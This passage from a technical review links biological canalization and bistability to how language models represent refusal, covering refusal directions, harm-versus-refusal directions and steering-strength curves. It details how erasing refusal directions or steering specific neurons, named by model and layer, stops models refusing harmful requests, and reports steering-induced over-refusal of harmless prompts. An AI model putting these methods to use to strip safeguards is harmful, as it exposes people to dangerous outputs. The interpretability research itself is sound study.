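where both variations are standard deviations and the sensitivity is the slope of the curve that relates outcome to disturbance. Sensitivity is also separate from the average outcome. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* describes canalization as a fall in variance with no shift in the mean.

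Waddington raised several lines of flies at both 25 °C and 18 °C without heat shock. The original strain had no broken crossveins at either temperature, so its measured sensitivity to temperature was zero. In one line descended from the selected flies, the share of flies with broken crossveins rose from 19% at 25 °C to 91% at 18 °C, about 10 percentage points per degree. In another, it rose from 95% to 100%, less than one point per degree.

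The two low figures may overstate the buffering, since a percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100. Refusal rates have the same problem. If a model refuses a prompt 50% of the time, raising the log-odds of refusal by 0.5 takes the rate to 62%. If it refuses 98% of the time, the same increase takes the rate only to 98.8%. The second prompt looks about 15 times less sensitive on the percentage scale, despite the equal change in log-odds. A test for canalization should therefore use the log-odds, or at least start from prompts with similar refusal rates.

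### Canalizing rules

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman defined a formal version of canalization for networks of genes that are either on or off. In such a network, a Boolean rule sets each gene's next state from the current states of its inputs. A rule is canalizing if at least one input has a value that fixes the output, whatever the other inputs are.

Take a gene that is on only when its activator is present and its repressor is absent:

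| Activator | Repressor | Gene |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | off |
| absent | present | off |
| present | absent | on |
| present | present | off |

If the activator is absent, the gene is off whether or not the repressor is present, so the rule is canalizing. A present repressor also keeps the gene off regardless of the activator. By contrast, under the "exclusive or" rule a gene is on when exactly one of its two inputs is present, so neither input alone can determine the result.

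The two rules differ in sensitivity. If we pick a row of the table at random and flip one of its two inputs at random, the gene's state changes half the time, whereas under exclusive or it changes every time. Neither rule has memory, since the same inputs always give the same output.

A canalizing rule describes one gene, while Waddington's idea concerned whole traits. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks*, a study of the genes that divide the fly's body into segments, notes that researchers can look for stability at either level.

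### Robustness as a by-product

Waddington believed that canalization evolved because selection favoured one best form. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, tested whether it needs such selection. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each a network of 10 genes. The activity of gene *i* at the next step was

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ sⱼ*(*t*)),

where *wᵢⱼ* is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, positive if it activates and negative if it represses. The function *f* is a steep sigmoid running from −1 to 1. The program repeated this step until the activities settled, and the settled pattern counted as the individual's form. It discarded any network that had not settled after 100 steps.

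To measure sensitivity to mutation, Siegal and Bergman replaced one randomly chosen connection with a new random value and recorded how much the settled pattern changed. They did this 10 times for each individual and averaged the results.

Sensitivity fell sharply over 400 generations when selection strongly favoured the founder's pattern. It fell about as fast when selection was weaker, and still fell when every settled pattern was equally acceptable. In that last case the patterns drifted far from the founder's, so selection was not preserving them. The requirement to settle was enough to produce robustness. Networks with more connections ended up less sensitive than sparse ones.

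Sensitivity fell even when the researchers excluded the mutants that failed to settle, so the drop can't be explained entirely by networks settling more often after a mutation. In the densest networks, the share of mutations that left a network able to settle rose from 73% to 95%.

Siegal and Bergman concede that it is hard to imagine a natural setting where an animal must develop stably but its form makes no difference. They argue that selection for stable development and selection for a best form usually act together, and that biologists should not credit robustness to the latter without evidence. Similarly, a language model's refusals may withstand small changes to its weights even if it was never trained for that robustness. The simulations do not test for memory, because all the networks in each simulation started from the same pattern of activity.

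### Valleys that vanish

Waddington drew each cell-fate decision as one valley splitting into two. In *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape* (2012), James Ferrell argued that this is wrong for cell-fate induction, one of the main ways cells choose a fate. In induction, an outside signal pushes a cell into a new type. In Ferrell's model, the cell's current valley disappears and the cell rolls into another that was already there.

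A landscape whose height at position *x* is *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *sx* behaves this way. With no signal (*s* = 0), it has valleys at −1 and 1. As *s* rises, the landscape tilts until the left valley vanishes at about *s* = 0.385, and a ball resting there rolls into the right valley. When *s* returns to 0, the left valley reappears, but the ball stays in the right one. In the equation for a switch with memory, the low state vanishes in the same way at the upper threshold.

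Splitting valleys do fit another process, lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other until they differ. The landscape's height could then be *x*⁴/4 − *rx*²/2. There is one valley, at 0, when *r* is negative, and there are two, at √*r* and −√*r*, when *r* is positive. Small differences determine which of the two the ball enters. If *r* falls below zero again, the valleys merge and the ball returns to 0. A release test would therefore miss this kind of bistability, because it lasts only as long as the signal does.

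Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, extend the argument to cells with two possible new fates. In one arrangement, the starting valley lies between the other two, and the signal determines which side opens, so all the cells take the same fate. In the other, the starting valley has a single exit, and the signal determines where it leads. Near the point where the destination changes, random noise sends some cells to each fate. Noise during the decision can therefore produce a mixture of fates even when each resulting state is stable.

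### Canalized but not bistable

A process can be strongly canalized with only one stable course. Let *y* be its deviation from its normal path, *p* an outside push and *k* the strength of the correction:

d*y*/d*t* = *p* − *ky*

Under a constant push *p*, the deviation settles at *p*/*k*, so the sensitivity is 1/*k*. A push of 1 moves the process 1 unit off its path when *k* = 1, but only 0.1 units when *k* = 10. After the push ends, the deviation shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*kt*), and the process rejoins its path whatever its history. Raising *k* makes the process more canalized but never adds a second stable state.

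By contrast, a bistable system close to one of its thresholds has memory but little canalization, because a small disturbance can switch it permanently. A cell type that keeps its identity for years despite many disturbances has both.

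## Whether refusal lies along one direction

The equations for cells and embryos each follow a single quantity, such as the amount of a protein or the distance from a path. A language model's activation at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers. If refusal depended on one combination of those numbers, researchers could plot the model's behaviour against that combination, as biologists plot a cell's behaviour against a protein level.

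### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by recording a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, at the same layer and position in the text. They average the activations for each set of prompts and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Features that vary in the same way within both sets, such as length, largely cancel, leaving whatever distinguishes the two sets on average.

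Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average to (1, 3). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, −1). Researchers compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are orthogonal (perpendicular). In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

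If a model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, the two averages differ both in how harmful the requests are and in whether the model is about to refuse. The direction found by subtracting them could stand for either difference, or for a mixture.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer after the researchers erased the chosen direction from their activations. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests too; Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list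 three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Erasing the direction had little effect on the models' other behavior. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because many of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

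Arditi and colleagues call the direction they found both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their experiments support this in that removing the direction stopped refusals and adding it caused them. The experiments do not rule out other directions with the same two properties, since the search was designed to return one per model. The researchers describe the result as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something with no simple name.

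### Where the scale begins

A direction has no zero point of its own. Erasing one treats an activation of all zeros as neutral, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that real activations are often far from zero. They measure from the average harmless activation instead. If **v** is an activation, **m** the harmless average and **r** the refusal direction, the position along the direction is

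α = **r** · (**v** − **m**) / |**r**|²

so that the average harmless prompt has α = 0 and the average harmful prompt has α = 1. In the two-number example, the harmful prompts are at 0.8 and 1.2 and the harmless ones at 0.1 and −0.1. A function like this, with a constant as well as a linear term, is called affine. The constant made a practical difference in one of the ten models they tested, which produced gibberish when they ignored it and normal text when they included it.

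Adding a fixed amount to α still leaves a harmful prompt with a higher α than a harmless one. Marshall and colleagues also set α to the same value for every prompt. If refusal depended on α alone, the model should then refuse harmful and harmless prompts at equal rates. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates nearly matched when α was slightly beyond the average for either harmful or harmless prompts, but they matched less closely when α was between the two averages.

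Saturation could explain why refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts match at extreme values of α. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are 8α − 4, plus 1 for a harmful prompt and minus 1 for a harmless one, because of some factor that α doesn't capture. At α = 1.5, both prompts have a refusal probability above 99.9%. At α = 0.5, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. α clearly mostly determines whether Llama 3 8B refuses, but equal rates at the extremes cannot show that it is the only factor.

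### Clusters and cones

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six models of up to about 3 billion parameters, then reduced the activations to a few dimensions using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. They scored how well the two groups separated, with 0 meaning complete overlap and −1 very strong separation. The best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 under PCA and from −0.65 to −0.89 under UMAP.

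This does not show that a straight boundary fails. PCA does not use the harm labels, so if activations vary more with topic than with harm, it can discard the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. UMAP is designed to produce compact clusters. The scores also compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, whether or not the model refused them.

The study's comparison between layers shows that a refusal direction is specific to a particular layer of a particular model. In the Qwen2 models, the PCA separation was strongest within the first four layers. In the Bloom models, it peaked at the fifth and sixth layers and then weakened, and in Llama 3.2 3B it kept growing with depth.

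Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made a more direct case against a single direction. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and set two requirements. Adding more of the direction had to raise the probability of refusal steadily, and erasing it had to stop refusals without changing the replies to harmless prompts. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets both requirements. Each region was a cone, which consists of all the sums

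λ₁**b**₁ + λ₂**b**₂ + … + λₙ**b**ₙ

where the **b**s are orthogonal directions and none of the λs is negative. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Effectiveness fell less in larger models, possibly because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one).

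A model can have a cone of refusal directions and still decide whether to refuse by comparing one final score with one threshold. For example, a model might add up five of its activation numbers and refuse if the total is above 4.5. A harmful prompt sets each number to 1, for a total of 5. Increasing any of the five, or any mixture of them, moves a harmless prompt towards refusal. Erasing any one lowers the harmful prompt's total to 4, and the model complies. This model therefore has five orthogonal refusal directions, and any mixture of them is also a refusal direction.

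In real models, later layers can mix directions that start out orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one of two orthogonal refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which erasing either direction leaves the other equally strong at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still affected refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together affected refusal more than erasing one. This suggests several partly separate contributions to refusal, which may or may not be added into a single sum. The researchers caution that all their searches used the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

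### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A user may ask for something the model cannot do, leave out essential information, or ask about the model's childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

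The researchers then steered each model along each direction and measured refusals on 200 prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Under strong steering along any of the directions, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The direction did affect how the model worded its refusals. Steering along the direction for human-like questions made it stress that it is not a person, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

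This agreement is the evidence behind the comparison to a single control knob. Part of it is a ceiling effect, since any direction that promotes refusal will reach 100% if the push is strong enough. Weaker pushes reportedly also raised both rates together, though directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. Qwen 7B fits the pattern badly in one case, where steering along the direction for incomplete requests gave refusal rates of 50% and 47%, almost the same as its rates without steering.

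The researchers used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions had in common. These separate networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. A small core of entries was active in all kinds of refusal, and many others were active in only one or a few. Averaging the ten entries most associated with a kind of refusal gave a direction that again raised both refusal rates, while random entries had a much weaker and less regular effect.

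Erasing the directions showed differences between them that adding them had not. Erasing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. In the model that sums five numbers, this would happen if safety requests and incomplete requests raised different numbers. Adding to any of the numbers raises the total for every prompt, but erasing one changes the total only for prompts that raise that number.

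### A threshold that moves

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to describe the knob. It assumes that each case produces a noisy internal score and that the observer responds whenever the score exceeds a threshold. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that take images as well as text. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

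sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a threshold of 0. Lowering only the threshold, to −0.77, makes the model more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. It then refuses 98% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones.

Steering along the 11 directions increased refusals, but accuracy on the 200 prompts stayed close to 50%, so the extra refusals did not fall mainly on the prompts that should have been refused. Signal detection theory assumes that the same score and threshold always give the same response, whatever came before. It describes average refusal rates well, but this does not test the assumption if every request comes without a history.

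### Recognising harm and refusing

The internal score might measure how harmful the request seems, with the model refusing when the score passes some level. This idea is testable only if harm and refusal are separate quantities inside the model.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a difference between harmfulness and refusal in cases where a model wrongly answered or refused a request. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with some fixed formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.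 The activations thus reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and whether the model would refuse it at the end of the prompt.

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the earlier token position, gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report in slides that its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

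To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers told a model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as make a cake, and asked whether this could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

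The first of these results is more convincing. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a refusal word, so a direction that promotes refusal words would favour "No" whatever the model's assessment of harm. Similarly, a reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work by promoting refusal words directly.

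Other studies disagree about how far apart the two directions are:

- *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at every layer between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal.
- Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the similarity in Llama 3.1 8B peaked around layer 12 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28.
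- *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similarities between 0.76 and 0.97 of the attainable maximum, in the models where it could estimate both directions.

The differences may come from the choice of model, layer and token position. The choice of prompts also matters. If a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt and almost nothing else, the directions for harmfulness and refusal will look alike, and only the prompts it wrongly answers or refuses can distinguish them.

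### One harm score, one threshold?

In the simplest account of how a graded harm score *h* relates to refusal, the log-odds of refusal equal *ah* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. A push that raises *h* more should then also raise refusals more.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed harm directions for 11 categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, and removed from each the component that all harmful prompts share. They then steered three models along what remained while giving them harmless prompts, and measured refusals and answers to the question about harm. Directions that raised harm judgements more also tended to raise refusals more, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model.

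The exceptions are large, however. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering along the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts that the model called harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgements by just 5.1 points and caused 7.1% refusals. No single increasing function of one harm score can produce both results. The model must weigh kinds of harm differently when it decides whether to refuse, or the two tasks must read different signals. (The study detected refusals with a list of stock phrases, so it may have missed indirect ones.)

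A threshold on a weighted sum of several harm scores would also pass this test, and it would still have no memory. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that pushing a model along the harm direction in layer 10 had an effect that died out before the output. In that model at least, the harm direction may show that the model has detected harm without being what triggers refusal.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, traced how models go from detecting harm to refusing. They studied 18 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each before and after the training that makes it a chat assistant. To measure harm detection, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. To measure refusal, they passed the residual stream at each layer through the model's final scoring step and computed the log-odds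 of words that begin refusals against words that begin compliant answers.

Attention made harm easiest to detect in the early layers, even before assistant training. The feed-forward networks contributed most of the increase in the log-odds of refusal. Assistant training increased their contribution in all 18 pairs but did not consistently make harm easier to detect. It also shifted their contribution toward later layers, with the share from the last quarter of the layers rising from a median of 23% across models to 64%. Altering the early attention output changed the log-odds of refusal, and restoring the later feed-forward contributions to their original values removed much of that change, so the two stages appear to be connected.

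Weng and colleagues then studied six models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The feed-forward contribution to the log-odds of refusal was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer. If refusal built up through feedback, its log-odds might have climbed during the reasoning. At the start of the answer, the contribution raised the log-odds by 16.8 more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, a factor of about 19 million in the odds. With reasoning turned off, the difference was still 13.9. Differences this large reach far into the flat ends of the sigmoid, so the choice would look all-or-none even if every earlier step were graded.

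The timing is evidence only against a slow build-up that the measurement can detect. The measurement tracks words that would start a refusal, and there is no reason to expect those words in the middle of a model's reasoning. The model could settle on refusing early in its reasoning and carry that decision in a form the measurement does not detect.

### What linearity leaves open

A refusal direction does not by itself show that refusal is a simple threshold. In a threshold model, the log-odds of refusal is **w** · **v** + *b*, where **w** is a list of weights, **v** is the activation and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid then gives each activation a single refusal probability, regardless of earlier activations.

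A bistable system would show the same geometry. In the equation for a switch with memory, with feedback β = 1.8 and input *s* = 0.12, a cell's protein level settles at either 0.17 or 1.13. Suppose a researcher measured this protein and thousands of unrelated ones in cells that were on and cells that were off. The difference between the two groups' averages would be a direction made up almost entirely of the one protein. Raising that protein by 0.96, the difference between the two levels, would turn an off cell on, much as adding the refusal direction made Arditi and colleagues' models refuse. A linear probe with a cut-off at 0.62 would also sort every cell correctly.

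A more complicated geometry is not evidence of bistability either. The five-number model has a five-dimensional cone but no memory. A feedforward network can also have a curved boundary between refusal and compliance, so even if the clusters that Hildebrandt and colleagues found showed that the boundary is curved, they would not be evidence of two stable states.

The experiments on refusal directions also could not have detected memory, because they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones instead of giving the same request after different histories. When Arditi and colleagues steered a model, they kept the steering on for the whole reply, so they did not test whether its effect lasted after the steering stopped.

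Memory can arise even when the readout is linear, because a language model's output becomes part of its next input. Let the log-odds of refusing the current request be *a* + *kq*, where *a* depends on the request, *q* is 1 if the model refused the previous request and −1 if it complied, and *k* is the strength of the carryover. For a borderline request (*a* = 0), the model refuses half the time if *k* = 0, whatever it did before. If *k* = 3, it refuses 95% of the time after a refusal and 5% of the time after complying, so in a long series of borderline requests, runs of refusals or compliant answers would last 21 turns on average. A refusal direction computed from single prompts, which have no previous turn, would be the same in both cases.

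## How refusal responds to stronger steering

If refusal depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, each extra unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal, and the refusal rate follows a sigmoid. Researchers can check this by raising the steering strength in steps and recording how often a model refuses. Most of the curves rise and then level off, but some fall again, which a sigmoid can't explain.

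### Why the curves level off

Refusal rates level off partly because they cannot exceed 100%. Once a model refuses 99% of prompts, stronger steering can raise the rate by at most one percentage point, even if the log-odds of refusal keep rising.

Normalization also flattens the curve. Before a layer processes the residual stream, the model rescales the activation to a standard length while keeping its direction, so a steering vector ten times as long does not have ten times the effect.

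Very strong steering makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense, because the added vector overwhelms the activation's information about the prompt. A scoring method that looks only for refusals will record this as a drop in refusals, even though the model hasn't answered the prompt.

The refusal rate can flatten under stronger steering because of the upper limit on probability, normalization, or a collapse in the model's output. Distinguishing these causes requires measuring log-odds and fluency as well as refusal rates. If the limit on probability is the only cause, the log-odds of refusal keep rising after the rate has flattened. Normalization flattens the log-odds too, while collapse can be detected with measures of fluency.

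### The normalization curve

Hongliang Liu works out the effect of normalization in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. Let the residual stream have length *R*, and let the researcher add a vector of length *gR* at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length *R*√(1 + *g*²). The cosine of the angle θ between the sum and the added vector is the part of the sum that lies along the added vector, divided by the total length:

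cos θ = *gR* / (*R*√(1 + *g*²)) = *g*/√(1 + *g*²)

Cos θ is 0 when the activation has no component along the added vector and 1 when it points entirely that way. A vector half as long as the residual stream (*g* = 0.5) gives a cos θ of 0.45, one of equal length gives 0.71, and one twice as long gives 0.89. Doubling the length again, to *g* = 4, adds only 0.08.

Liu measured cos θ in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the added vectors were nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, but only experiments on behaviour can show how it depends on cos θ.

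Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of refusal are 12 cos θ − 5.4:

| Relative length *g* | cos θ | Log-odds of refusal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.4 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 5.3 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

The refusal rate is almost flat beyond *g* = 1 because it is already close to 100%, although the log-odds still rise by 2.2 between *g* = 1 and *g* = 2. Normalization keeps the log-odds from passing 6.6. If refusal depended half as strongly on direction, the log-odds would be 6 cos θ − 5.4, which cannot exceed 0.6, and no amount of steering would raise the refusal rate above 65%. If a curve levels off well below 100% while the text stays fluent, it may have reached the limit set by normalization, or some prompts may not respond to the steering.

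The same geometry helps to explain why strong steering ruins text. The original activation's share of the normalized activation is 1/√(1 + *g*²), which falls from 0.89 to 0.45 as *g* rises from 0.5 to 2. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a theoretical study, examines the limiting case. According to Pinto's summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the study found that very strong steering drives the model's next-token scores towards values that no longer depend on the prompt.

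### The window between flipping and collapse

Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Liu steered single neurons by varying that multiple. A neuron can control a behaviour only if the behaviour flips at a lower cos θ than the one at which the text collapses. Liu calls the gap between these two values the control window.

To find how much steering makes text collapse, Liu steered 24 random neurons in each model and tracked how repetitive the output became. Seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families collapsed at an average *g* between 1.4 and 1.8, or a cos θ of roughly 0.81 to 0.87. Gemma 3 4B collapsed at a *g* of only 0.31. Almost all the length of Gemma's residual stream lies along one dimension, so a vector that is short relative to the whole stream can still overwhelm the other dimensions.

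The refusal experiments pushed models out of refusing. The share of prompts on which this worked rose softly, with half the effect reached near cos θ = 0.45. Two harmless behaviours flipped sharply near 0.3: a switch from English to Chinese, and a switch from adding two numbers to multiplying them. In terms of length, the added vector had to be about half as long as the residual stream for refusal and about a third as long for the other two. The results for individual neurons vary more than these typical figures suggest:

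| Change in behaviour | Model | Flips at cos θ | Text collapses at cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Qwen3 4B | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Addition to multiplication | Qwen3.5 2B | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Stops refusing | Llama 3.1 8B (layer 27) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Stops refusing | Qwen3.5 2B | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Stops refusing | Llama 3.1 8B (layer 11) | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Stops refusing | Gemma 3 4B | never | 0.24 |

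The layer 11 neuron in Llama stopped refusals at a lower cos θ than either harmless switch needed. In a separate test of 15 refusal neurons, Liu predicted a flip near 0.45 for most of them. The nine with a measurable flipping point flipped at values from 0.22 to 0.70, a fourfold range in the length of the added vector. The predictions for these nine were off by about 0.13 on average, similar to the average error of 0.14 in predicting where text would collapse. The value of 0.45 is therefore only a rough centre for refusal.

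Gemma's closed window also applies only to this kind of intervention. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Gemma 2 9B refused nearly everything when steered along whole refusal directions.

The harmless switches may look sharper partly because their prompts, such as simple sums, are more alike, so a model should switch to multiplication at about the same steering strength for all of them. Harmful requests differ in topic, wording and severity, which would make them flip at a wider range of strengths and make the average change more gradual.

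*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that the language also changes sharply because activations for different languages occupy neighbouring regions. It reports that steering English text towards Chinese worked better with a strength chosen to land each activation in the middle of the neighbouring region than with a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations. The paper calls these regions basins, but a sharp border between two regions is enough to produce a threshold without any memory.

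The shape of a refusal curve also depends on how researchers define refusal. Liu found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that produced fluent replies with no refusal on 62% of harmful prompts, but none of those replies contained usable specifics. If replies without specifics counted as refusals, this neuron's curve would be flat.

### Curves for refusal directions

Most researchers steer refusal by adding the refusal direction rather than through single neurons. The vectors of the refusal neurons that Liu checked were almost orthogonal to that direction.

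The 11 steering directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* had different effects at moderate strengths. The refusal rate rose steeply and levelled off early with the directions for safety refusals, but levelled off only under stronger steering with those for refusals due to missing information or missing abilities.

The effect of steering also varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) steered models by adding directions for refusing unsafe requests and for declining questions the model cannot answer. Refusals rose sharply in a Llama model, moderately in a Qwen model and least in a Gemma model.

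A refusal curve can have a reported "threshold" without being steep. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested refusal-related features from a sparse autoencoder on 100 prompts at strengths from 0 to 20. It defined a feature's threshold as the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, after discarding replies whose text had collapsed. Under this definition, even a straight line has a threshold if it rises far enough.

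Steering a model towards refusal makes it refuse more often up to a point, but stronger steering then makes it refuse less. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusal and measured how often they refused unsafe requests. The refusal rate peaked at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to near zero. The peak was 90% to 95% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 40% to 77% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one, depending on the set of prompts. The steering also made the larger model refuse up to 52% of the safe requests in one test set.

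The researchers attribute the fall to damage to the model's internal representations. This is more plausible than a return to willing compliance, because there is no obvious reason why stronger steering towards refusal would promote compliance. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same rise and fall for other behaviours. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 personas, personality traits, writing styles and undesirable behaviours such as deception, but not refusal. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. The score usually rose and then fell as steering got stronger, while coherence dropped steadily. For a vegan persona, the score peaked at a higher strength when they computed the steering vector from more examples. The strength at which the score peaks can therefore depend on how well researchers have estimated the steering vector,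 as well as on the model.

### Potency and efficacy

Measuring at only one strength can be misleading even when the text is fluent. Suppose a certain strength stops 30% of refusals in one setting and 60% in another. Steering might have the same maximum effect in both settings but reach it at a lower strength in the second, or it might have a larger maximum effect in the second. Pharmacologists call the first explanation a difference in potency (the dose a drug needs) and the other a difference in efficacy (the drug's maximum effect).

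Pinto measured how the effect of steering changed with its strength, both in ordinary chat and in an agent set-up, where the model used tools to work through tasks over several turns. The midpoint of each curve is the strength that produces half the full effect. When the steering removed refusals, the midpoint in Qwen2.5 7B was 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent set-up. In OLMo 2 7B, the midpoints were 17.9 and 12.4. Pinto uses a separate term, "coherent efficacy", for whether the output is still coherent at a given strength.

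The size of the steering effect in the agent set-up relative to chat changed with steering strength. In OLMo, the effect was 3.9 times as large in the agent set-up as in chat at one strength, but 0.59 times as large at another. An experimenter who tested only one of these strengths could have concluded either that agents are much more sensitive to this steering than chatbots or that they are less sensitive.

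Another of Pinto's curves for OLMo shows how collapse can distort a fit. In the agent set-up, the response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43. Only 23% of replies were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The agent midpoint was 20 units above the chat midpoint in the fit, but the raw measurements crossed the halfway point about 4 units earlier in the agent set-up than in chat. Pinto excluded the result.

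The two curves come from different prompts, so their different midpoints show only that context moves the threshold. They don't show hysteresis, although the two branches of a hysteresis loop would also have different midpoints. The simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts such a shift without any memory, because its response is an S-shaped curve whose position depends on the context.

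Text that a model has already written is part of this context, so steering can affect refusal by changing that text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered models that reason in writing before they answer, using 100 harmful requests that they normally refused. Steering had less effect when the researchers held the written reasoning fixed than when they let the model rewrite it under steering. Holding the reasoning fixed prevents steering from acting through the text, much like cutting the feedback loop in frog eggs, which made their response to Mos much less steep. Measuring refusal across a range of steering strengths, with both fixed and rewritten reasoning, would show whether changes to the text make the response to steering steeper.

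### Gradual curves for other behaviours

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, measured a behaviour close to refusal. When Llama 3.3 70B received mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, it often asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali computed a direction for this behaviour from 50 requests and steered the model along it on 50 others:

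| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
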